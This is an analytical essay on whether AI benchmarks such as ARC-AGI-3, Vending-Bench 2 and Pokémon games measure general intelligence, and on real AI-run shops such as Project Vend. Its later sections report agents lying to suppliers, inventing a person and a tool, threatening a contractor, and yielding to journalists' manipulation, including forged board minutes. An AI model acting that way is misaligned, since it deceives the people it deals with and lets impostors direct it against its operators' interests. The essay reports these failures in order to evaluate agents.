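The lower score comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter, which produced the higher score, uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each reasoning setting:

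| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Remembered solutions probably don't explain the gap, because the games and the model were the same in both columns. The adapter contains no hints about the games. It mainly keeps the model from working out each game again after every move. OpenAI had already found this effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and condensed its history.

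OpenAI says that Sol finished *FireRed* from screenshots, yet the model scored only 7.8% on the non-public ARC games. Part of that gap came from the harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so the contrast is weaker evidence of reliance on memorised walkthroughs than it first appears.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW did too, and explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in less than two months.

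An agent could score 62.7% by solving every level with 26% more actions than people, or by solving only some levels but using as many actions as people do. ARC Prize observes that the best models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, so the second explanation is more likely. With the adapter, Astra at its "max" setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

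Whether the adapter is a legitimate aid depends on how general it is. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. This distinction makes sense because a custom harness can bring in its designer's knowledge of the games. The foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

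### What new games leave open

A model can't have memorised a route through a new game, but it may have practised on many similar games. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the style of a benchmark and solve them, then check the answers and train on the successful attempts. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that something like this probably happened, intentionally or not, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the ARC puzzles' colour code in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

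The same suspicion applies to Claude Opus 5's result on ARC-AGI-3, because Anthropic developed the model after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares that result with the model's performance on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and it improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, much as Fable 5 had named the parcel, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

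Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak game could be an isolated case, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole. Opus 5 probably got better at unfamiliar puzzles, but by less than its ARC score suggests. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the rest of the gain came from practice on similar games.

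ARC-AGI-3's games are also short, designed for people to finish in about 20 minutes each, and they follow fixed rules towards a definite end. A model can excel at them without being able to keep a shop running for a simulated year. The fan-made Team Rocket game is both new and long, taking a person perhaps 60 to 80 hours, but Fable 5 has played only about 1% of it.

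## Do these scores track general intelligence?

The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 around one definition of general intelligence, the ability to learn new skills efficiently. Researchers use the term in at least two other ways, so whether a vending balance or a completed Pokémon game is good evidence of general intelligence may depend on the definition.

The people who publish these scores often claim to measure something narrower than general intelligence. Epoch AI, for example, describes the target of Vending-Bench 2 as "long-horizon agentic reliability". Inferring general intelligence from reliability requires a further argument, which depends on construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 conference articles, explains that when construct validity is weak, high scores can lead to poorly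 supported scientific claims and misdirected research.

### Three meanings of the term

The oldest meaning comes from psychology. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single hidden quantity, *g*, lay behind all of them. In its simplest form, the idea is that person *i*'s score on test *j* is

score<sub>*ij*</sub> = *λ*<sub>*j*</sub> *g*<sub>*i*</sub> + *e*<sub>*ij*</sub>

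Here *g*<sub>*i*</sub> is the person's general ability, and *e*<sub>*ij*</sub> covers everything else, such as special skills and luck. The loading *λ*<sub>*j*</sub> is how strongly the test depends on *g*. If all quantities are standardized, the general factor explains 64% of the variation in a test with a loading of 0.8. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that in people, one factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation across a set of tests. A benchmark that measures general intelligence in this sense should have a high loading.

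A general factor could reflect many small skills rather than a single ability. Each test might draw on dozens of these skills, and scores on any two tests would then correlate because the tests share some of them. Krakauer therefore separates the correlations, which are well established, from the claim that one mental capacity causes them.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a second meaning in 2007, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

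*Υ*(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum covers every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. *V* is the reward that agent *π* can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simpler environments count for more, and ten extra bits cut an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. Nobody can calculate *K* exactly, so the formula is a guide for designing tests. It favours breadth, because a single elaborate game such as *Pokémon Red*, which takes a long program to describe, would have almost no weight.

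In 2019, François Chollet defined a system as intelligent to the extent that it acquires new skills efficiently, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. Krakauer summarises the objection behind this definition, which is that developers can make a system skilled with enough training data, even if it has no general capacity to reason.

| Meaning | What a benchmark needs | How the vending and Pokémon tests fit |
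|---|---|---|
| A general factor | Scores that agree with what many other tests have in common | Researchers can check this statistically |
| Success across environments | Many different environments | Each test has only one |
| Efficient learning | Unfamiliar tasks and a measure of how fast the agent improves | Both tasks are partly familiar, and the final score doesn't isolate learning |

Researchers could use a simulated year of trading to measure learning, for example by checking whether an agent bargains better in autumn than in spring. In E-Commerce Bench, most agents did worse on repeat orders as the year went on, which a final bank balance wouldn't show.

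### What a long task can show

An agent that runs a shop for a year has to remember its orders, plan ahead and recover when a supplier fails. It would need the same abilities to write a large program or organise a conference. The main reason to treat success at a long task as a sign of general intelligence is that these abilities are useful in almost any environment.

An agent may have abilities such as planning and recovering from mistakes only in a narrow form. A car's navigation system plans a route and adjusts when the driver misses a turn, but it can't run a shop. Finishing a Pokémon game doesn't require general intelligence either, since a small neural network trained for the game finished *Pokémon Red* in February 2025.

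*Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) describes how a similar system works. Karten and colleagues cite it as an example of completing the game, but its agents play only about the first fifth, up to Cerulean City. The basic network has two million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A small language model with a billion parameters is 500 times larger. At each step, the network receives three small grey images of recent screens, a map of the places it has visited, the health and levels of its team, and a list of completed events. It then presses one of seven buttons.

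The researchers guided much of the agent's play through rewards. The agent gets 2 points for each completed event and 0.005 for each new tile it visits, and it also gets points for healing and for raising its team's levels. Without the reward for new tiles, it reached none of the milestones. When the researchers made that reward ten times larger, the agent put exploring ahead of everything else and rarely beat the first gym leader. The researchers also started each run after the errand with Oak's Parcel, because the errand requires going back to an earlier town. A language model playing from the beginning has to choose its own goals.

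One quest in Pokémon needs memory, as the argument for long tasks says, but a network with four million parameters has enough to finish it. In a house outside Cerulean City, the player has to help a character called Bill by doing three things in the right order without leaving. In one version of the system, 71% of agents visited the house but only 19% finished the quest. A version with a simple built-in memory reached the city in 49% of runs and finished the quest in 48%. One run of Claude 3.7 Sonnet got permanently stuck on the same quest.

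Narrow systems also beat language models in Karten and colleagues' Pokémon battling competition. The top entrants all used reinforcement learning or searched through possible moves, and teams that extended the organisers' trained networks took 13 of the 16 places in the final tournament.

The usual reply is that success is much stronger evidence of general intelligence when nobody trained the system for the task. Suppose a generally capable agent would finish a game 80% of the time. A narrow system trained on that game might also finish it 80% of the time, so a win wouldn't help us tell the two apart. If a narrow system without that training would finish only 2% of the time, a win by an untrained system is 40 times as likely if it is generally capable than if it is narrow. The percentages are invented, but the conclusion depends only on the ratios between them.

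This reply was stronger in early 2025 than it is now. *FireRed* was not new to Claude Fable 5, which had memorized parts of it. Vending may be familiar too. Petersson has suggested that Anthropic removed training in business skills before Claude Opus 4.8, which would mean that earlier Claude models had received some. Developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell how much practice a model has had. Researchers also can't judge how broad an agent's abilities are from one victory, so they have to compare its results across many tests.

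### The general factor in model scores

Several groups have looked for a general factor by treating language models as test-takers. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a strong general factor, using data from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) has the largest collection of benchmarks, with 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Its BenchPress method predicts missing scores.

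| Analysis | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor explains 65.6% of variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor explains 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First factor explains 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | Two factors explain 91% to 98% |

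The percentages are not directly comparable. Only 23.3% of the cells in the BenchPress matrix contain a score, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated the 91% to 98% from small blocks with no gaps. One block has 13 benchmarks and six models. After subtracting each benchmark's average, six models can differ along at most five independent dimensions, so the best two would explain at least 40% of the variation even in random numbers. A better argument for two factors is that they predicted hidden scores more accurately than one factor or three or more. With this method, BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 points on hidden scores.

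A general factor can also be strong without fully describing the scores. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a statistical model with only one factor fitted poorly, so they had to add a second, weaker factor for knowledge, reading and writing. They interpret the general factor as achievement more than intelligence, since it may reflect how much an AI model has learned. An AI model could therefore score high on the general factor without learning new skills efficiently, which Chollet's definition of intelligence requires.

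*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) suggests model size as another possible explanation for correlated scores. In the study that found three factors, the comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. If larger models do better at most tasks, test scores will correlate even if the models have no separate faculty of general reasoning.

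Vending-Bench 2 is one of the 133 benchmarks in BenchPress, all of which load on the first factor with the same sign and fairly similar strength. This agreement is partly built in, so it isn't direct evidence that vending tracks general ability. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated the loadings after filling in missing scores with a method that assumes a small number of shared factors. A benchmark could be included with only eight published scores, leaving the other 76 to be estimated this way. When they used only published scores, 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlated positively with the general factor. That is better evidence of a connection, but it doesn't show how strong the connection is for vending.

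### How a shared rise inflates correlations

Newer models tend to be better than older ones at nearly everything, which can make two unrelated skills look connected. Suppose developers train models separately for law and programming, and training in one never helps with the other. Typical scores in both rise by 10 points a year. Individual models vary around this trend independently, with a standard deviation of 5 points on each test.

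Among models released evenly over three years, the trend contributes a variance of 30²/12 = 75 to each test, and individual differences contribute 25. The correlation between the tests is then

75 / (75 + 25) = 0.75

Among models released within a single year, the trend contributes only 10²/12 ≈ 8.3 to the variance, and the correlation falls to 0.25, although the two skills are unrelated in both cases.

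One remedy is to calculate the correlation that remains after allowing for release date. If *r*<sub>*xy*</sub> is the correlation between two tests, and *r*<sub>*xt*</sub> and *r*<sub>*yt*</sub> are their correlations with the date, it is

(*r*<sub>*xy*</sub> − *r*<sub>*xt*</sub> *r*<sub>*yt*</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>*xt*</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>*yt*</sub>²))

In the three-year example, each test has a correlation of about 0.87 with the date, and the formula correctly gives zero. But if models improve over time because they are becoming more generally intelligent, adjusting for the date removes part of what we want to measure. A comparison of models released at about the same time is easier to interpret, but it includes fewer models.

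Krakauer looked for a common factor in models' scores on four older tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The first factor explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that models became more specialised when developers began training them to reason at length. Four models are far too few to establish that, and Krakauer calls the finding provisional.

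The shared rise is a particular problem for interpreting the scores of record holders on Vending-Bench 2, because release date accounts for 95% of the variation in those scores, a correlation of about 0.97. Any index that rose steadily over the same months would correlate strongly with these records, whatever it measured.

### Are Pokémon battles unrelated to other tests?

Karten, Grigsby and the other PokéAgent organisers argue that Pokémon battles measure something that standard benchmarks miss. Their evidence comes from a separate part of the competition, the Battling Track, which uses the online simulator Pokémon Showdown. Two players choose their moves at the same time, usually from about nine options, and neither knows the other's full team of Pokémon at the start. A player's GXE is the estimated probability of beating a randomly chosen opponent.

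Karten and colleagues compared the GXE of 16 language models with an earlier BenchPress matrix of 49 benchmarks. Two factors explained 91% of the variance in those benchmarks but only 27% of the variance in GXE. The rank correlation between GXE and a standard benchmark, ignoring sign, averaged 0.45 and never exceeded 0.77. They concluded that battling is "nearly orthogonal" to standard benchmarks, or almost unrelated.

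All these figures are uncertain because they are based on only 16 models. A standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a rank correlation *ρ* is to convert it to *z* = artanh(*ρ*), use a standard error of √((1 + *ρ*²/2)/(*n* − 3)), and convert the ends of the interval back. For the last row of the table, the 27% is treated as a squared correlation.

| Result | Reported value | Rough 95% interval |
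|---|---|---|
| A benchmark with the average correlation | 0.45 | −0.09 to 0.78 |
| The benchmark with the highest correlation | 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.93 |
| Variance in GXE that two factors explain | 27% | 0% to 67% |

The intervals assume that each benchmark had scores for all 16 models, and they would be wider if some scores were missing. The highest of the 49 correlations is probably partly due to luck. Ignoring the signs of the correlations also raises their average, which would be about 0.21 with 16 models even if there were no real relationship. The observed average of 0.45 is well above that, but the benchmarks are so similar that one chance ordering of the models could raise most of the 49 correlations together.

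"Nearly orthogonal" is therefore too strong. A correlation of 0.45 is moderate, and the 27% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52. The data suggest that battle scores have less in common with standard benchmarks than those benchmarks have with each other, since even the top of the interval, 67%, is well below 91%. But that comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers derived the two factors from those same standard benchmarks. A fairer test would leave out one standard benchmark at a time, calculate the factors from the other 48, and see how much they explain of the one left out.

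Errors in the battle scores would also weaken the correlations. Karten and colleagues report each model's total cost and average cost per game. Dividing the total by the average suggests that MiniMax M2.5 played about 11 games and Kimi K2.5 about 18. After 11 games, the measured win rate of a player who wins half the time has a standard error of 15 percentage points. The organisers' main rating required at least 250 battles in the qualifying round for agents entered by human teams.

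The models' settings may also matter. DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3.5 Plus produced fewer than ten tokens per turn, so they apparently chose their moves with almost no written reasoning. They ranked 12th and last of 14 models. Grok-3 Mini, which wrote about 1,260 tokens per turn, ranked above the larger Grok-3, which wrote nine. More text doesn't always help, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 54 tokens per turn, although that count may leave out hidden reasoning. If developers reported their standard benchmark scores with long reasoning switched on, some of the disagreement between those scores and this ranking comes from comparing the same model in two modes.

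Battles are also a poor substitute for a full game, so we can't conclude from these scores that finishing *FireRed* is unrelated to other abilities. The battles lasted only about 18 to 24 turns on average. The harness describes the situation in text, estimates the opponent's likely moves from records of human games, and can search a few moves ahead. The model doesn't have to read a screen, find its way through a cave or keep notes for weeks. It does have to recover from mistakes, and Karten and colleagues saw weaker models turn a small tactical error into a lost game.

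If battling really were unrelated to everything else, it would be a poor measure of general intelligence in Spearman's sense, because its loading on the general factor would be zero. It could still be a valuable benchmark, since evaluators would learn something from it that they couldn't predict from other scores. A benchmark that closely follows the general factor adds little new information. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the strong agreement among ten popular tests as a limitation, because it suggests that many of them measure the same thing.

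### Strong models with modest vending scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index each combine results from many tests into one number per model. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 rank far higher on such general indices than in vending. Opus 5.5 made $9,235 on average, less than the older Opus 4.7. Fable 5.1 made $5,422, which put it outside the top ten on Andon Labs' September 2026 leaderboard.

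Two models can't settle the question, but they can strongly affect a rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on two lists of *n* models, Spearman's formula is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose ten models rank in the same order on a general index and in vending, except that the top model on the index comes last in vending. The other nine each move up one place, so the squared rank differences add up to 81 + 9 = 90 and Spearman's *ρ* falls from 1 to 0.45. Any correlation between vending and a general index would therefore depend heavily on whether the list includes Fable 5.1.

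Release order is a rough proxy for general ability that doesn't depend on which tests an index includes. A developer's new models are usually better overall than the ones they replace, and Krakauer found that scores on the general factor rose with release date. If vending scores track general ability, newer models should usually earn more. The table uses the leaderboard and Andon Labs' results for three newer models.

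| Family, oldest model first | Mean final balances | Rank correlation with release order |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 | $35, $3,887, $9,047, $10,537 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol | $7,524, $9,619, $15,515, $14,428 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 5, 5.5 | $8,018, $10,937, $11,182, $9,235 | 0.4 |

In 15 of the 18 pairs within these families, the newer model earned more. This fits the idea that vending scores reflect broad improvement, but it would also happen if developers had increasingly trained their models on business tasks. Each family's correlation is weak evidence on its own, because four models would fall into perfect order by chance one time in 24. The Claude row also leaves out Opus 4.8, which did much worse than Opus 4.7 but has no published average. If it earned less than the other four, the correlation for Claude would drop to 0.3.

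The correlation also depends on the range of models compared. A list that runs from Grok 4.3, with $35, to Astra, with $15,515, would probably produce a high correlation with almost any general index, because weak models do badly at most things. The correlation among the ten best models could be much lower. In BenchPress's data from May 2026, GPT-5.5 ranked first on the general factor and Claude Opus 4.7 second, but Opus 4.7 earned about 45% more in vending. Comparisons among the best models are more relevant to a buyer choosing between two of them.

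Luck explains some of the mismatch. If Fable 5.1 had five runs that varied as much as those of Opus 5, and the published ± figures are standard deviations, the $5,760 gap between the two models has a 95% interval of roughly $3,200 to $8,400. If the figures are standard errors, the interval just reaches zero. The gap of about $10,100 between Fable 5.1 and Astra is too large to be explained by luck in either case.

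Reluctance to cheat is a less convincing explanation. Opus 5.5 and the earlier Fable 5 both lied to suppliers, and no model can form a cartel when it plays alone. Safeguards could lower a score if they blocked some of a model's replies or passed them to a weaker model, but an order for soda seems unlikely to trigger them. An evaluator could check by counting blocked replies.

Differences in training seem more likely. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that their second factor separates kinds of task instead of ranking models by strength, and they cite work that links it to how much a model trained on each kind of task. Claude models may have had less practice at running a business, or the way they use reasoning may suit short tests better than a year of trading. Opus 4.8 did better at vending with less reasoning, while models score higher on many standard tests when they reason more.

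BenchPress could help separate these explanations. An evaluator could hide the vending scores, predict them from five other benchmarks, and compare them with the actual balances. If the predictions were as accurate as they are for most benchmarks, the vending scores would add little to a general index. If they were accurate for most developers but consistently too high for Claude, training or conduct would be a better explanation than luck.

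### Does practice at a game carry over?

Correlations show only that models good at one task tend to be good at another. But if a training experiment shows that practice at a game makes a model better at unrelated work, the game must exercise some ability that the other work also needs.

There is some evidence that scores on short games track general intelligence. lmgame-Bench, a 2025 paper that introduced a set of video games for testing language models, reported that reinforcement learning on a single game improved a model's results on games it had not practised and on planning tasks outside the set. But games such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, resemble other planning puzzles and take far fewer steps than Pokémon. We therefore can't infer from this result whether practice at a months-long task would improve a model's memory or its ability to recover from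 mistakes in other work.

Hamburg PokéRunners found that small networks trained on Pokémon showed little transfer, even within the game. The scripts that a language model wrote for the winning team suggest that the model has widely useful abilities, but they don't show that playing the game develops those abilities.

The closest thing to a training experiment for Vending-Bench is an accidental comparison between two Claude models. Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7, yet it was one of the two most successful models in METR's test of speeding up the training of a language model. If Petersson is right that Opus 4.8 did worse because it lacked business training, a vending score depends partly on specific practice, and strengths elsewhere don't fully make up for losing it. His explanation is still a guess, and Anthropic could test it by restoring the business training and changing nothing else.

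## Do simulated results predict work in the real world?

Since early 2025, Andon Labs has also put agents much like those in Vending-Bench in charge of real shops, which tests the benchmark more directly than comparing it with other benchmarks does. Running a real shop involves difficulties that the simulation leaves out. In Vending-Bench 2, suppliers may cheat and customers may ask for refunds, but customers don't persistently bargain for discounts. A real agent also relies on people to count the stock correctly, and it can break real laws and lose real money. Several people may message it at once, whereas in the first Vending-Bench time passed only when the agent called a tool.

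### A month in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices, kept notes and talked with customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon's staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. Part of the business was still simulated, because Claudius could not e-mail outsiders and Andon secretly played the wholesaler. But the customers were real, and they caused most of the trouble.

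The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800, according to AI Central's *AI Runs the Store*. The steepest drop came from metal cubes. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others followed, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Customers also talked it into discount codes and free goods. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% employee discount, Claudius said it would end discount codes, but brought them back within days. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius promised only to keep the request in mind.

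It made some mistakes without pressure from anyone. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. On 31 March 2025, it described a conversation about restocking with an invented Andon employee called Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning, it promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many e-mails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after noticing that it was April Fool's Day and inventing a meeting at which security had explained everything as a joke for the occasion.

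Anthropic doesn't know what caused this. It attributed many of the commercial mistakes to poor tools and to Claude's training as a helpful assistant, and expected better software to fix many of these.

### A new model, new tools and a boss

Anthropic tested that expectation in a second phase, described in its follow-up report, *Project Vend* (December 2025). Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, keep records on customers, set reminders and collect payment before ordering. A person still had to approve its purchases. A second agent, Clothius, designed T-shirts and other merchandise, and a third, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive.

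The shop did much better. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. According to *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*, a French account of the company's history, the best models were running the office machine at a profit by late 2025. Anthropic was more cautious, noting that Claudius could not yet reliably make money even on its most popular items.

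The chief executive, Seymour Cash, probably contributed little. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, and the number of free items halved. But it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it tripled refunds. Seymour Cash and Claudius sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". In one message, Seymour Cash put the shop's revenue at $2,649.20 and its target at $15,000, but miscalculated the difference by $64. Both agents ran on the same model, so they tended to have the same blind spots.

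Anthropic had more success with a simple procedure that required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering any request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic. The model, the tools and the instructions all changed during the same months, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Anthropic says that its employees, who were the customers, had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

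Employees who kept trying still found weaknesses. An engineer proposed that the shop agree in advance on a price for onions to be delivered in January, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A simulated shop has no labour law, so an agent could make this kind of mistake all year without losing money.

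### Seventy journalists

In November 2025, Anthropic and Andon installed a similar kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal*. Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, a Hebrew edition of the reporter's account, describes three weeks of trading with a starting budget of $1,000. The kiosk had no sensors or locks, so the agent relied on people to tell it what was in stock. At first the agent needed approval for every order, but later it could spend up to $80 per purchase without approval.

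The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7 and followed its rules strictly while only a handful of employees could message it. Then the newspaper let in almost 70 journalists. One of them exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, after which it began giving goods away. Another cited an invented company rule, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. The headline of the English original, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), gives the loss as only "hundreds of dollars", possibly because the newspaper returned the PlayStation.

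Anthropic then switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour Cash. For a while the agents refused discounts and odd requests. But one of the journalists produced a forged document giving the business's purpose as spreading fun among the staff, along with forged minutes of a board meeting suspending the chief executive's powers. The two agents discussed the papers, accepted them, and made everything free again.

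Futurism compared this episode with the $8,000 that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged in simulation a few months later and called the newer model a major improvement. It probably is, but the comparison can't show that, because the simulation doesn't include journalists like those in the real episode.

### Losing track or giving in

These failures are of at least two kinds. An agent that imagines a colleague has lost track of its situation, which is a failure of long-term coherence. An agent that accepts forged meeting minutes may still be tracking its situation correctly and err only in trusting the wrong person.

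Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) has more examples of both. By August 2025, the company had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, run by six models. The machines had sold just over $14,000 of goods to more than 500 people, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from Andon's staff. The table combines cases from all these deployments.

| Episode | Model | Main failure | Does Vending-Bench 2 test for it? |
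|---|---|---|---|
| Promised to deliver goods in a blazer | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Coherence | Yes |
| Declared a "nuclear" payment crisis | Claude Sonnet 4 | Coherence | Yes |
| Sold $50 of store credit for $1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Judgment, eagerness to please | Hardly |
| Invented a tool for filling Amazon carts | GPT-5 | Honesty | Partly |
| Agreed to sell MacBooks for $5 | Not named | Failure to spot an impostor | No |
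| Accepted forged board minutes | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Trust in the wrong people | Hardly |
| Agreed to an illegal onion contract | Claude Sonnet 4 or 4.5 | Knowledge of the law | No |

The simulation revealed coherence failures similar to those that later appeared in real shops, at least in models of that generation. In the payment crisis, customers wanted refunds that only Andon's staff could issue, and the staff did not answer for about half an hour. The agent wrote page after page about the annihilation of its "empire" and filled its task list with useless entries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reacted in much the same way to a late delivery in the first Vending-Bench, ending with a report to the FBI.

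The simulation gave much less warning of how easily people could manipulate the agents. When a customer asked to buy credit for later, the agent offered $50 of credit for $1. Another customer bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then paid the $1,000 out of the credit. The same agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for a dollar. Its promises would have cost around $493,000 to keep, but it asked Andon for guidance and the orders were cancelled. In the MacBook case, people had copied an Andon employee's Slack profile. The agent could see only the display name, so the harness was partly at fault, and the person who had to approve purchases stopped the order. The shops' recorded losses therefore understate how badly the agents would have done alone.

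These offices were also harder on the agents than an ordinary shop would be. Andon Labs says people at every site usually tried to trick the agents several times a day. The tricks included forged board minutes, which an ordinary shop would rarely face. An agent might therefore do better among ordinary customers than it did here.

The two kinds of failure can also be hard to separate. Anthropic and Andon suggested that Claudius gave in at the newspaper because its context window had filled up and it lost track of its goals. The sequence of events fits that explanation, but Claudius may also have given in simply because 70 people kept pressing it. An evaluator could show the same forged minutes to a fresh agent and to one with three weeks of history. If only the agent with the history gave in, better memory might solve the problem, but if both did, the agent would need a way to check who is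 entitled to give it orders.

### A shop with rent to pay

In 2026, Andon moved on to larger businesses. It signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a credit card to Luna, an agent based on Claude, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna manages two human employees at the shop, Andon Market, which sells snacks, candles and books. A second agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm and has taken in 44,000 Swedish kronor over an unspecified period, according to the news page *Andon Labs*.

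Both businesses lost money at first because of rent and wages, though Andon says newer models have run them better. A reporter from the news site SFGate visited the shop around September and found no customers, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In the same month, Andon began offering outsiders Pion, the software that runs its businesses. Andon acknowledged that the projects running on Pion were still losing money, according to *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), a Russian news report. This seems to conflict with the office machine's profit in late 2025, unless Andon meant the projects taken together.

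A loss at Andon Market is weak evidence about the agent's ability. The rent is about $250 a day, 125 times the daily fee in Vending-Bench 2, and the $100,000 would cover 13 months of rent with nothing left for wages or stock. Andon chose these terms, and the founders say they opened the shop to learn what agents can't yet do rather than to make a profit. To judge Luna fairly, we would need to know how well a human manager could have done with the same shop.

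Petersson's experience suggests another gap between simulation and reality. He told Fortune (2026) that the agent is very good at a single task but "gets a bit overwhelmed" when people ask for a hundred things in parallel. He nevertheless thinks agents can already take over a vending machine operation and could run something like Walmart in two years, though he also sells software for this purpose.

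### Fifteen companies and twelve sales

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from late 2026, models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. The benchmark's page listed 15 ventures, five run by models from each of three developers. The totals and averages below are calculated from the individual results.

| Developer | Sales | Total loss | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
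|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | $447 | $89 | $18, $254 |
| Anthropic | 11 | $1,013 | $203 | $95, $503 |
| Google | 1 | $1,282 | $256 | $130, $311 |

Santa Picked Up and Rescheck Desk made the most sales, with four each. Same Day Funeral Programs had the largest loss, $503, and made two sales.

The available source for the rules is weak. SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026) consists of AI-written summaries. According to them, each venture got $1,000 and 77 hours, and two of the models were GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The summaries' averages match Andon's list, but one summary wrongly describes Claude as the only model with any revenue. A Google venture called ClearLoad also made a sale.

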